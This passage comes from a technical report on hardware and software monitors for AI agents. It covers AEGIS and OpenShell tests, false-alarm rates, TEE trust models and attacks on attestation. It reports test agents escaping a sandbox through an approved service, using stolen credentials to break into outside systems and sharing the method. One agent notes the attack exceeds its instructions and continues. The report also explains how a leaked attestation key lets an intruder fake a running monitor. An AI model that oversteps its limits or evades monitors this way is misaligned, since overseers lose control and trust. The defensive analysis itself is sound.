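The researchers used the simulation to test which parts of AEGIS mattered. Without signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool. With them, it caught all four. However, the researchers had created the compromised-tool attack themselves, and an attacker who worded the hidden instructions differently might avoid the signatures. In the live test, AEGIS also had evidence from a sensitive file the agent opened and the data it sent, so signatures may matter less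 in practice than in the simulation.

The 75% also depends on several kinds of rule. The researchers removed the data limits, the check for sensitive files and the comparison between agents in turn, and AEGIS missed one attack each time. Folder rules on their own caught none of the four attacks. Three simpler defences (a filter for outgoing data, a file audit and a strict sandbox) each caught two, and a program that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

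AEGIS might stop the support ticket if its profile had a low enough data limit. The limit would have to apply only to the support site, because the agent needs to send its model far more than 200 KB in a night. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles and that people still need to review those profiles where security matters most.

They also ran AEGIS on 42 harmless actions in six workflows and got no false alarms. That is encouraging but doesn't say much about rare errors. If a test has *n* independent trials and no errors, the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

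1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 42 trials this is about 7%. AEGIS's real rate may be far lower, but it would take many more trials to show it.

### An AI reviewer that made 416 decisions

Rules can also be too strict. If the migration agent needs a software package from a site that isn't on its list, OpenShell will block the download, and the migration may stall until morning.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature that lets an agent propose a narrow change to its network policy after a refusal. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the change, and an approved change takes effect while the agent is running. The agent can add an explanation, but the developer approves the exact rule, not the explanation. This distinction is useful because an agent could give a convincing reason for a rule that grants more access than the agent needs.

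A person can approve proposals only while awake, so NVIDIA has experimented with an AI reviewer. In NVIDIA's GitHub test, the reviewer made 416 decisions over 12 sessions totalling nine hours, an average of one every 78 seconds. A person could hardly have reviewed proposals carefully at that pace, although agents doing ordinary work would presumably ask for approval less often.

It isn't clear which check caught the mistake. OpenShell has a policy prover, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* describes as based on formal logic. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, covers the underlying method, including how to express an OpenShell policy as logical formulas. To check a new policy against a limit, the prover looks for a request *r* such that

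the new policy allows *r*, and the limit forbids *r*

If such a request exists, the new policy grants too much, but if the prover shows that none can exist, the policy stays within the limit. This check doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is. However, Biometric Update calls the proposal "malformed", so OpenShell may have rejected it only because it was badly written. In that case, a well-written proposal for the same access might have got through.

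One error in 416 is a rate of 0.24%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.006% to 1.3%, even if the decisions were independent. They probably weren't, because an agent can learn from each rejection. The 416 decisions may also include many harmless proposals. If only 50 were requests for write access, the reviewer wrongly approved 2% of the dangerous proposals.

The result for the whole system is even less certain. No write succeeded in 12 sessions, so the formula above gives an upper limit of about 22% on the chance of a successful write per session. The check after the reviewer had to catch only one mistake, so there is almost no evidence about how often it would fail.

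Small tests like these are still worth running because they can reveal common failures, and the GitHub test revealed a mistake by the reviewer. At the same rate of decisions and errors, a twelve-hour run would include about 1.3 wrong approvals, so an AI reviewer needs another check behind it. Small tests can't rule out rare failures or attacks that the testers didn't think of. Tests of slow attacks are even rarer. Chu reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, for example by planting false information in an agent's long-term memory.

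### One false alarm in 10,000 actions

A low error rate can still cause a lot of trouble over a long run. Suppose the migration agent performs 10,000 harmless actions overnight, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of such actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

| False alarm rate per action | Average number of false alarms per run | Chance of at least one |
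|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% |

If every alarm automatically shuts the agent down, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.01% of actions will let the agent finish on only 37% of nights. If the agent has to start from the beginning after each shutdown, it will perform about 17,200 actions on average before it completes the job. A twelve-hour migration would then take nearly 21 hours of work, plus the time spent waiting for someone to restart the agent. Saving progress after each batch avoids most of the repeated work but not the waiting.

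Frequent false alarms also make real ones easier to miss. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such jobs, and the agent does something seriously wrong in one of them. Even if the monitor catches that run, it will also stop about 630 harmless ones. A security team that has restarted hundreds of harmless agents will probably not examine the next alarm closely.

In practice the errors won't be independent. A classifier tends to make the same mistake about similar actions, so it might wrongly flag every batch that contains foreign addresses but no other batches. Fewer runs would then have false alarms than the formula predicts, but an affected run could have hundreds. These repeated errors are easier to deal with because the security team can find the cause and fix it.

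The simplest improvement is to reserve shutdown for serious violations and use milder responses for the rest, as AEGIS does. A monitor could also hold a suspicious action while a slower classifier or a person checks it. If this second check wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, the chance of a needless shutdown falls from 63% to about 10%. But the second check will also dismiss some real violations. If each check recognises 90% of them, and their errors are independent, only 81% will pass both checks and be confirmed as violations.

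A monitor's maker would need a large test to show that its false alarm rate is low enough for automatic shutdown. Demonstrating a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless actions without a false alarm, by the formula for trials without errors. The migration agent performs that many actions in only three nights, though the test should include many different jobs.

### Could NVIDIA's platform have stopped the Hugging Face break-in?

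In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. When NVIDIA launched its platform in September, its vice president Justin Boitano told reporters, "From what we know, this new security platform could have stopped the breach". He added that leading AI companies would have had to be using the platform early on to evaluate their models (Associated Press, 2026).

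NVIDIA has an interest in this claim beyond selling the platform. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* reports that NVIDIA agreed earlier in September to buy Hugging Face for about 13 billion US dollars. The article also describes Sentry as new and reports that NVIDIA previewed OpenShell in March, so OpenAI could have tried an early version of OpenShell before the break-in, but probably not Sentry.

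Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that the attacking agents combined security flaws with stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's production systems. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's presentation, explains that they escaped through the one service their rules allowed them to contact. The agents worked on the escape together and shared the method so that others could use it.

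| What the agents did | Boundary they crossed | What might have stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted the approved service and exploited flaws in it | None at first, because their rules allowed the contact | A narrower rule about what they could request |
| Gained wider access rights on that service | Credential | A supervisor that held the agents' credentials and limited their use |
| Reached the internet through the service | Network | A rule limiting the service's own connections |
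| Shared the method with other agents | None, unless the test required the agents to work separately | A rule against contact between agents |
| Entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials | Network and credential | A block on connections to outside systems |

OpenShell blocks any destination that its policy doesn't allow, so it would have stopped an agent that tried to contact Hugging Face directly. But the agents in this incident were already restricted to a list of approved destinations, and they escaped through a service on it. If OpenAI had copied that list into OpenShell, it would have let the agents contact that service too.

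OpenShell can also limit the kinds of request an agent makes, which might have been enough. A service that only has to deliver files, for example, needs to accept only a few kinds of request. But somebody would have had to write that narrower rule before anyone knew about the flaws. Keeping credentials away from the agents would also have helped, but a supervisor can withhold only the credentials it manages, not those an agent steals from another system.

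Sentry's usefulness would have depended on where its cards were installed. A card in the agents' server could have inspected their requests to the approved service. But the service's connections to the internet would have left from its own machine, so that machine would also have needed a monitored card with a strict list of allowed destinations.

A classifier would have had unusual difficulty because the agents were taking a hacking test. Raising an alarm at every attack would have constantly interrupted the assigned work. The classifier would have needed to distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, which is easier with a list of addresses. The agents' reasoning might have provided better evidence. According to GitLab, one agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its instructions, and then continued. A classifier could plausibly have flagged a statement like that.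 HotHardware reports that, according to NVIDIA, Sentry can inspect agents' reasoning.

Having many agents would have made an alarm more likely. For example, if 300 agents took part and a monitor had an independent 1% chance of noticing each one, it would have had a 95% chance of noticing at least one. The real figure would be lower because the agents shared their methods, so a monitor that missed one would probably have missed many. Quarantining a single agent would have left the others running, so somebody would have had to treat the first alarm as a reason to stop the whole test.

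GitLab says the agents took roughly half an hour to take over the approved service, so there would have been time to intervene. In this case, recognising the attack mattered much more than stopping an agent within milliseconds.

Boitano's "could" is therefore reasonable if OpenAI had written narrower rules than it did or had also monitored the approved service. Some news reports used stronger wording that has much less support, such as ITPro's statement that the platform "would have prevented" the break-in. ITPro also noticed that OpenAI was missing from NVIDIA's list of supporters in September. By October, NVIDIA had named OpenAI among the companies working with its architecture, but that doesn't show that OpenAI uses it to test models.

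A replay of the incident would be better evidence. Security engineers who don't know how the agents escaped could write the rules for the same hacking test, and researchers could then run the test in a sealed copy of the original network, with the same flaws in the approved service.

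## Who and what must be trusted

A company that moves its monitor off the host no longer has to trust the host's operating system, but must instead trust a chip, its firmware, its administrators and anyone who can open the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how a TEE divides control among three parties. A cloud provider runs the chip, a chip maker secures it, and a customer controls the data. If one of them turns hostile, the remaining protection depends on which one it is and where the monitor runs.

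### Five possible adversaries

#### The agent

Designers chose all three placements to protect the monitor from the agent. Each can do this only if the agent can't exploit a bug in the monitor by sending it malformed data. A monitor on a DPU also depends on the host being unable to manage the card, and a probe on the accelerator also depends on the agent being unable to break into the software that runs the model.

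A supervisor in a confidential virtual machine also needs that machine to itself. AMD's paper on SEV-SNP (2020) treats the virtual machine as fully trusted and responsible for protecting itself.

#### An intruder on the host

The intruder may be a person or an escaped agent. Confidential virtual machines are meant for this case. AMD assumes the host's hypervisor, drivers and start-up firmware are malicious and may be working together. Intel also places the server's administrator outside the trust boundary of TDX, its equivalent technology.

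Both companies treat add-on devices as untrusted too, and AMD gives network cards as an example. Anyone who also runs a monitor on a DPU therefore has two monitors, neither of which depends on the other being trustworthy.

The intruder can still deny processor time to the supervisor's virtual machine. This does little harm in Airlock, because the agent can't reach the network or its files without the supervisor. It is more dangerous when a monitor only observes and raises alarms, because the agent can keep running without it. The security team should therefore treat silence from such a monitor as an alarm.

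An intruder may also learn secrets by observing how a virtual machine uses shared hardware, such as processor caches. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who reported that a malicious host could infer sensitive data this way. Intel says that software inside the virtual machine can prevent such leaks if its programmers follow the company's guidelines. In a supervisor, following them matters most for the code that handles real passwords.

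A DPU has its own processor, so an intruder on the host can't starve it in the same way. But the intruder can falsify the memory that the DPU reads.

#### The operator

The operator runs the servers and may be a cloud provider or the company that uses the agent. A monitor on a DPU offers little protection against a dishonest operator, because the operator's administrators write the monitor's rules and can log in to the DPU.

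With a confidential virtual machine, the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider as much. In a presentation on attestation, AMD assumes that an untrusted provider may misconfigure the server or start the virtual machine incorrectly. The customer can detect this from the attestation report and withhold its passwords from the machine. This works only if the customer checks the report and the provider hasn't physically attacked the machine.

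The protection also ends at the edge of the virtual machine. Forough and colleagues point out that a boundary around one component doesn't automatically cover the rest of an agent's pipeline. A dishonest operator could leave the supervisor alone and alter the customer records before the agent reads them. The operator could also run a second, unmonitored agent on another server, and the first server's reports would not reveal it.

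#### Someone with physical access

A technician, a thief or the operator could remove a server's DPU or connect the server to the network by another route. Researchers showed in 2025 that a capable attacker with physical access can also defeat confidential virtual machines. The main defences are the building's locked racks, cameras and vetted staff. An agent can't open a server itself, but it could try to persuade a technician to do so.

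#### The chip maker and its supply chain

No placement of the monitor protects against the company that made the chip. That company signs the firmware and certifies the keys that sign the attestation reports. If it signed firmware that switched the monitor off, a verifier that relied on the company's reference values would accept that firmware as genuine.

Mistakes are probably more common than malice. For example, the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw Google found in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The flaw allowed malicious microcode to load on machines that used SEV-SNP.

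The supply chain adds further risks. In its security model for CCA, the technology behind Airlock, Arm (2021) notes that a factory may make some chips in an unsecured state for testing, and that some firmware includes debugging functions that reveal data. Different companies may also sign different parts of the firmware. A verifier needs accurate records of all this and depends on the same supply chain to provide them.

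| Adversary | Monitor on a DPU | Monitor in its own confidential virtual machine | Monitor on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Holds if the host can't manage the card and the monitor has no exploitable bug | Holds if the supervisor has no exploitable bug | Holds if the agent can't exploit the software that runs the model |
| An intruder on the host | Holds for network traffic, but memory readings may be false | Holds, but the intruder can stop it | Holds if the GPU is in confidential mode and its virtual machine is secure |
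| The operator | Fails, because the operator controls the card | Holds against software changes if an outsider checks the attestation | Holds only with rules that the operator can't change, as in the proposed guarantee processor |
| Someone with physical access | Fails without a secure building | Fails without a secure building | Needs a secure building or a tamper-resistant enclosure |
| The chip maker or its supply chain | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless outsiders can audit the design and the finished chips |

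### What the makers exclude from their guarantees

Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA all publish the limits of what their technologies protect against. NVIDIA's are in the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

| Technology | Excluded from the guarantee |
|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Physical attacks on memory while the virtual machine is running; some leaks through shared hardware; a host that refuses to run the virtual machine |
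| Intel TDX | Physical attacks that put back old memory contents; denial of service by the host |
| Arm CCA, minimum version | Physical attacks on the host's hardware |
| NVIDIA confidential mode for GPUs | "Sophisticated physical attacks"; denial of service |

AMD's exclusions are the clearest. Intel's white paper on TDX is more ambiguous. It says TDX helps defend against limited forms of physical attack, including capturing and modifying the contents of memory, but Intel has since classed several attacks of this kind as out of scope. A customer who had read only the white paper could reasonably have expected more protection.

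NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur don't define how these differ from sophisticated ones. One stated goal is to prevent devices attached to memory or to the connection between chips from leaking data. However, they explain that the virtual machine's data sits in the host's memory, where the processor's maker is responsible for encrypting it. NVIDIA's protection for that data therefore can't be stronger than Intel's or AMD's.

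Arm lets the companies that manufacture its processor designs add stronger memory protection than the minimum, so a customer who wants to use Airlock has to ask what protection the particular chip has. NVIDIA's list covers its GPUs, and the same promises may not apply to a BlueField card.

### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

In 2020, AMD justified its exclusion by saying that attacks on running memory were very complex and required significant access and resources. Five years later, such attacks had become much cheaper. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment and reports a setup that cost less than $1,000.

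Researchers have reported at least four such attacks:

- **TEE.fail** required physical access to the server and let the researchers extract attestation keys from Intel machines and secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both replied that physical attacks were out of scope.
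- **WireTap** also required physical access and exposed secrets protected by SGX, Intel's older TEE for parts of programs, and Intel said that it didn't plan to list the attack as a vulnerability.
- **Battering RAM** required physical access and let researchers read and change memory that SGX protects, which Intel again called out of scope, though it recommended an optional integrity check on newer processors.
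- **A memory-aliasing attack on SEV-SNP** required physical access to the motherboard and high-level control of the host's software, and could break both the secrecy and the integrity of a virtual machine, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says that the company plans no fix because the attack is outside its threat model.

The makers' replies mostly match what they had published before. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so customers can't expect a patch. The researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel advises anyone who relies on a server to find out how well its owner protects it physically.

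### How a leaked key makes a false monitor look genuine

An attestation key is supposed to exist only inside the chip. Suppose somebody extracts one from a server, and an intruder who has a copy takes over the machine that runs the migration agent. The intruder switches off the supervisor and waits for the next check:

1. The verifier sends a new nonce.
2. The intruder writes a report that contains the nonce and the hash of the approved supervisor. The hash isn't secret.
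3. The intruder signs the report with the leaked key and sends it back.
4. The verifier finds a valid signature, a genuine certificate from the chip's maker, the right nonce and the right hash. It releases the database passwords.

Every check passes although no supervisor is running. More frequent checks wouldn't help, because the intruder can sign a new report each time.

The intruder doesn't need physical access to the migration server. A key is a short number that anyone can copy, so a physical attack on one server can lead to software attacks on many others. An agent could use a leaked key as easily as a person could.

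Chuang and colleagues showed this with real software. They used an extracted key to sign false reports and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU workloads without TEE protection and still passed the attestation checks. They attacked the keys of server processors, not DPUs, but the same reasoning applies to any device that proves its identity with a stored key.

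A chip maker can revoke a leaked key only after learning about the leak. Keeping the server's firmware up to date isn't enough either. When a researcher said in 2024 that he had extracted two root keys for SGX, Intel (2024) replied that the tested systems lacked the latest fixes and recommended settings. But the machines in TEE.fail had Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status.

The most practical defence is to accept only known machines instead of any genuine chip. A company with 500 servers can record the certificates of those 500 machines and reject all others. A key stolen from any other machine is then useless, so an attacker has to physically reach one of the company's own servers. Intel says owners can use certificates this way to show which machines they control. Some blockchain projects responded to TEE.fail by adding similar lists, or by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud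 data centre.

### Guarding one's own agents and checking somebody else's

Physical attacks are a manageable risk for the company with the migration agent, and its main threat is software. The company controls the building, or has chosen a cloud provider that does, and it wants the monitor to work. If it keeps a list of its own servers' certificates, TEE.fail adds little risk.

A regulator checking whether an AI company monitors its agents can't assume that the company is honest or that the hardware is safe from tampering, because the company may have a reason to cheat and controls the building. It could pass every remote check while running its agents without a monitor. A foreign state checking compliance with a treaty would face the same problem, and the operator's government might help hide a violation.

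BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, used TDX so that its users didn't have to trust the people who ran its machines, although TDX's makers had designed it for data centres with trustworthy operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from advance knowledge of users' transactions without being detected.

#### Tamper-resistant enclosures

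This is why the enclosure around the proposed guarantee processor matters. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two types. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough to verify what an operator did in the past. A tamper-responding enclosure permanently disables the accelerator when someone tries to break in. Promises about what an operator will do require this second type, because otherwise the operator could openly break the seal and keep using the chip.

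Tamper evidence is most useful against large-scale cheating. Suppose the operator has 10,000 accelerators and has tampered with 1% of them. Inspecting 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the operator has tampered with only one, the chance is 3%. These inspections could therefore work well against a secret training run that needs thousands of chips, but poorly against a single unmonitored agent that needs only a few.

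It is also unclear how strong the enclosures would be. O'Gara and colleagues say that the protection may have to withstand attacks by states, and list this as an open research problem. Petrie and Aarne note that someone could also divert chips from the supply chain before the guarantee processor is added. A regulator therefore needs a count of all the chips as well as a monitor on the known ones. Counting them is easier than it may seem because, according to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and a few companies dominate their supply.

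#### Open designs

The operator also has reason to distrust the regulator, because a device that reads an AI company's work could contain a backdoor for stealing its model or shutting down its data centre. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an open-source design that outsiders can audit, and updates that take effect only if enough of the agreed parties approve them. A cloud provider might be able to act as a trusted intermediary within one country, but rival states may not find anyone they would all trust with that much access.

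Openness and tamper resistance partly conflict. The operator can read the published design but can't open its own device to confirm that the chip inside matches. Each side could choose random devices from every batch and take them apart. This would make a hidden difference from the design unlikely but not impossible, and it would destroy some expensive hardware.

Cost will affect whether operators accept these measures. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support.

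### One supplier or several

Hardwareluxx points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the system that controls them. NVIDIA also vouches for its own cards during attestation. The operator sets the policy but depends on NVIDIA for nearly everything that enforces it.

There are good reasons to buy the whole system from one maker. NVIDIA can design the servers so that an agent has no route around the card, and can test all the parts together. A company that runs its agents on NVIDIA's chips already has to trust NVIDIA, and buying the monitor from someone else gives another company access to the agent's messages. Other suppliers also have less access to the hardware, including GPU memory in confidential mode.

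The main argument against a single supplier is that one mistake could affect both the agent's machine and its monitor. A stolen signing key could do the same if the supplier used it for both products. The supplier also has a commercial reason to play down its monitor's failures.

Adding a supplier helps only if the systems are arranged so that either one can stop the agent. Suppose each supplier's product has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious flaw. The results are very different for the two possible arrangements:

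| Arrangement | Chance that protection fails |
|---|---|
| Either product alone can stop the agent | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% |
| Both products have to work | 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% |

NVIDIA's confidential mode on an Intel server is an example of the second arrangement, because the GPU's protection depends on Intel's security as well as NVIDIA's. Chuang and colleagues broke Intel's attestation and used that to get past NVIDIA's checks. Running Airlock on one company's processor and inspecting network traffic on another company's DPU would be closer to the first arrangement, at least for actions that have to cross the network.

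Outside audits may be more valuable than a second brand of hardware. Intel and Microsoft jointly reviewed TDX and found several vulnerabilities, three of which would have let an attacker forge attestation data or completely take over the module that protects the virtual machines. Google reviewed a later version but couldn't get the source code of one component and didn't check for some kinds of data leak.

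NVIDIA's GPUs are harder to audit. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source part of the GPUs' confidential computing system was the module that connects the GPU to the operating system. If NVIDIA published its firmware's source code, outsiders could look for flaws and, if they could build an identical file, compare its hash with the one in an attestation report. Switching to another company's GPU wouldn't allow these checks if its source code were also unpublished.

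### The privacy cost of a monitor that reads everything

A monitor that reads everything can collect private messages as well as passwords and customer records. If an agent has access to the company's email, the monitor will receive messages from people outside the company who don't know the monitor exists.

Chip makers treat visibility into customers' workloads as a danger when they sell confidential computing. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's confidential mode disables even the GPU's performance counters and prevents the server's management controller from reaching customers' data. A monitor that reads prompts in full has access to far more information than the counters could reveal.

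A company could also use the records for purposes other than safety, such as measuring how its employees use agents. Misuse would be more serious if a government required monitors in every data centre. O'Gara and colleagues, who support research on hardware verification, warn that governments could use such verification to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. They also mention the risk to trade secrets, and want rules on who may access the information and how they may use it.

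To expose less sensitive information, the monitor could read everything but report very little, as a guarantee processor would. For example, a company's monitor could report that an agent sent no customer records to an unapproved address, without storing the records it checked.

If the company published the monitor's code, the people whose data passes through it could check that it keeps only the results, and attestation could show them that the server loaded this version. In Proof-of-Guardrail, Jin and colleagues similarly make the guardrail public and keep the agent private. But a leaked key would undermine this assurance too, so it depends on the operator's physical security.

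If investigators need more than short reports, the company could encrypt the full messages, keep them for a few weeks, and split the decryption key between the security team and a data protection officer so that neither could read them alone.
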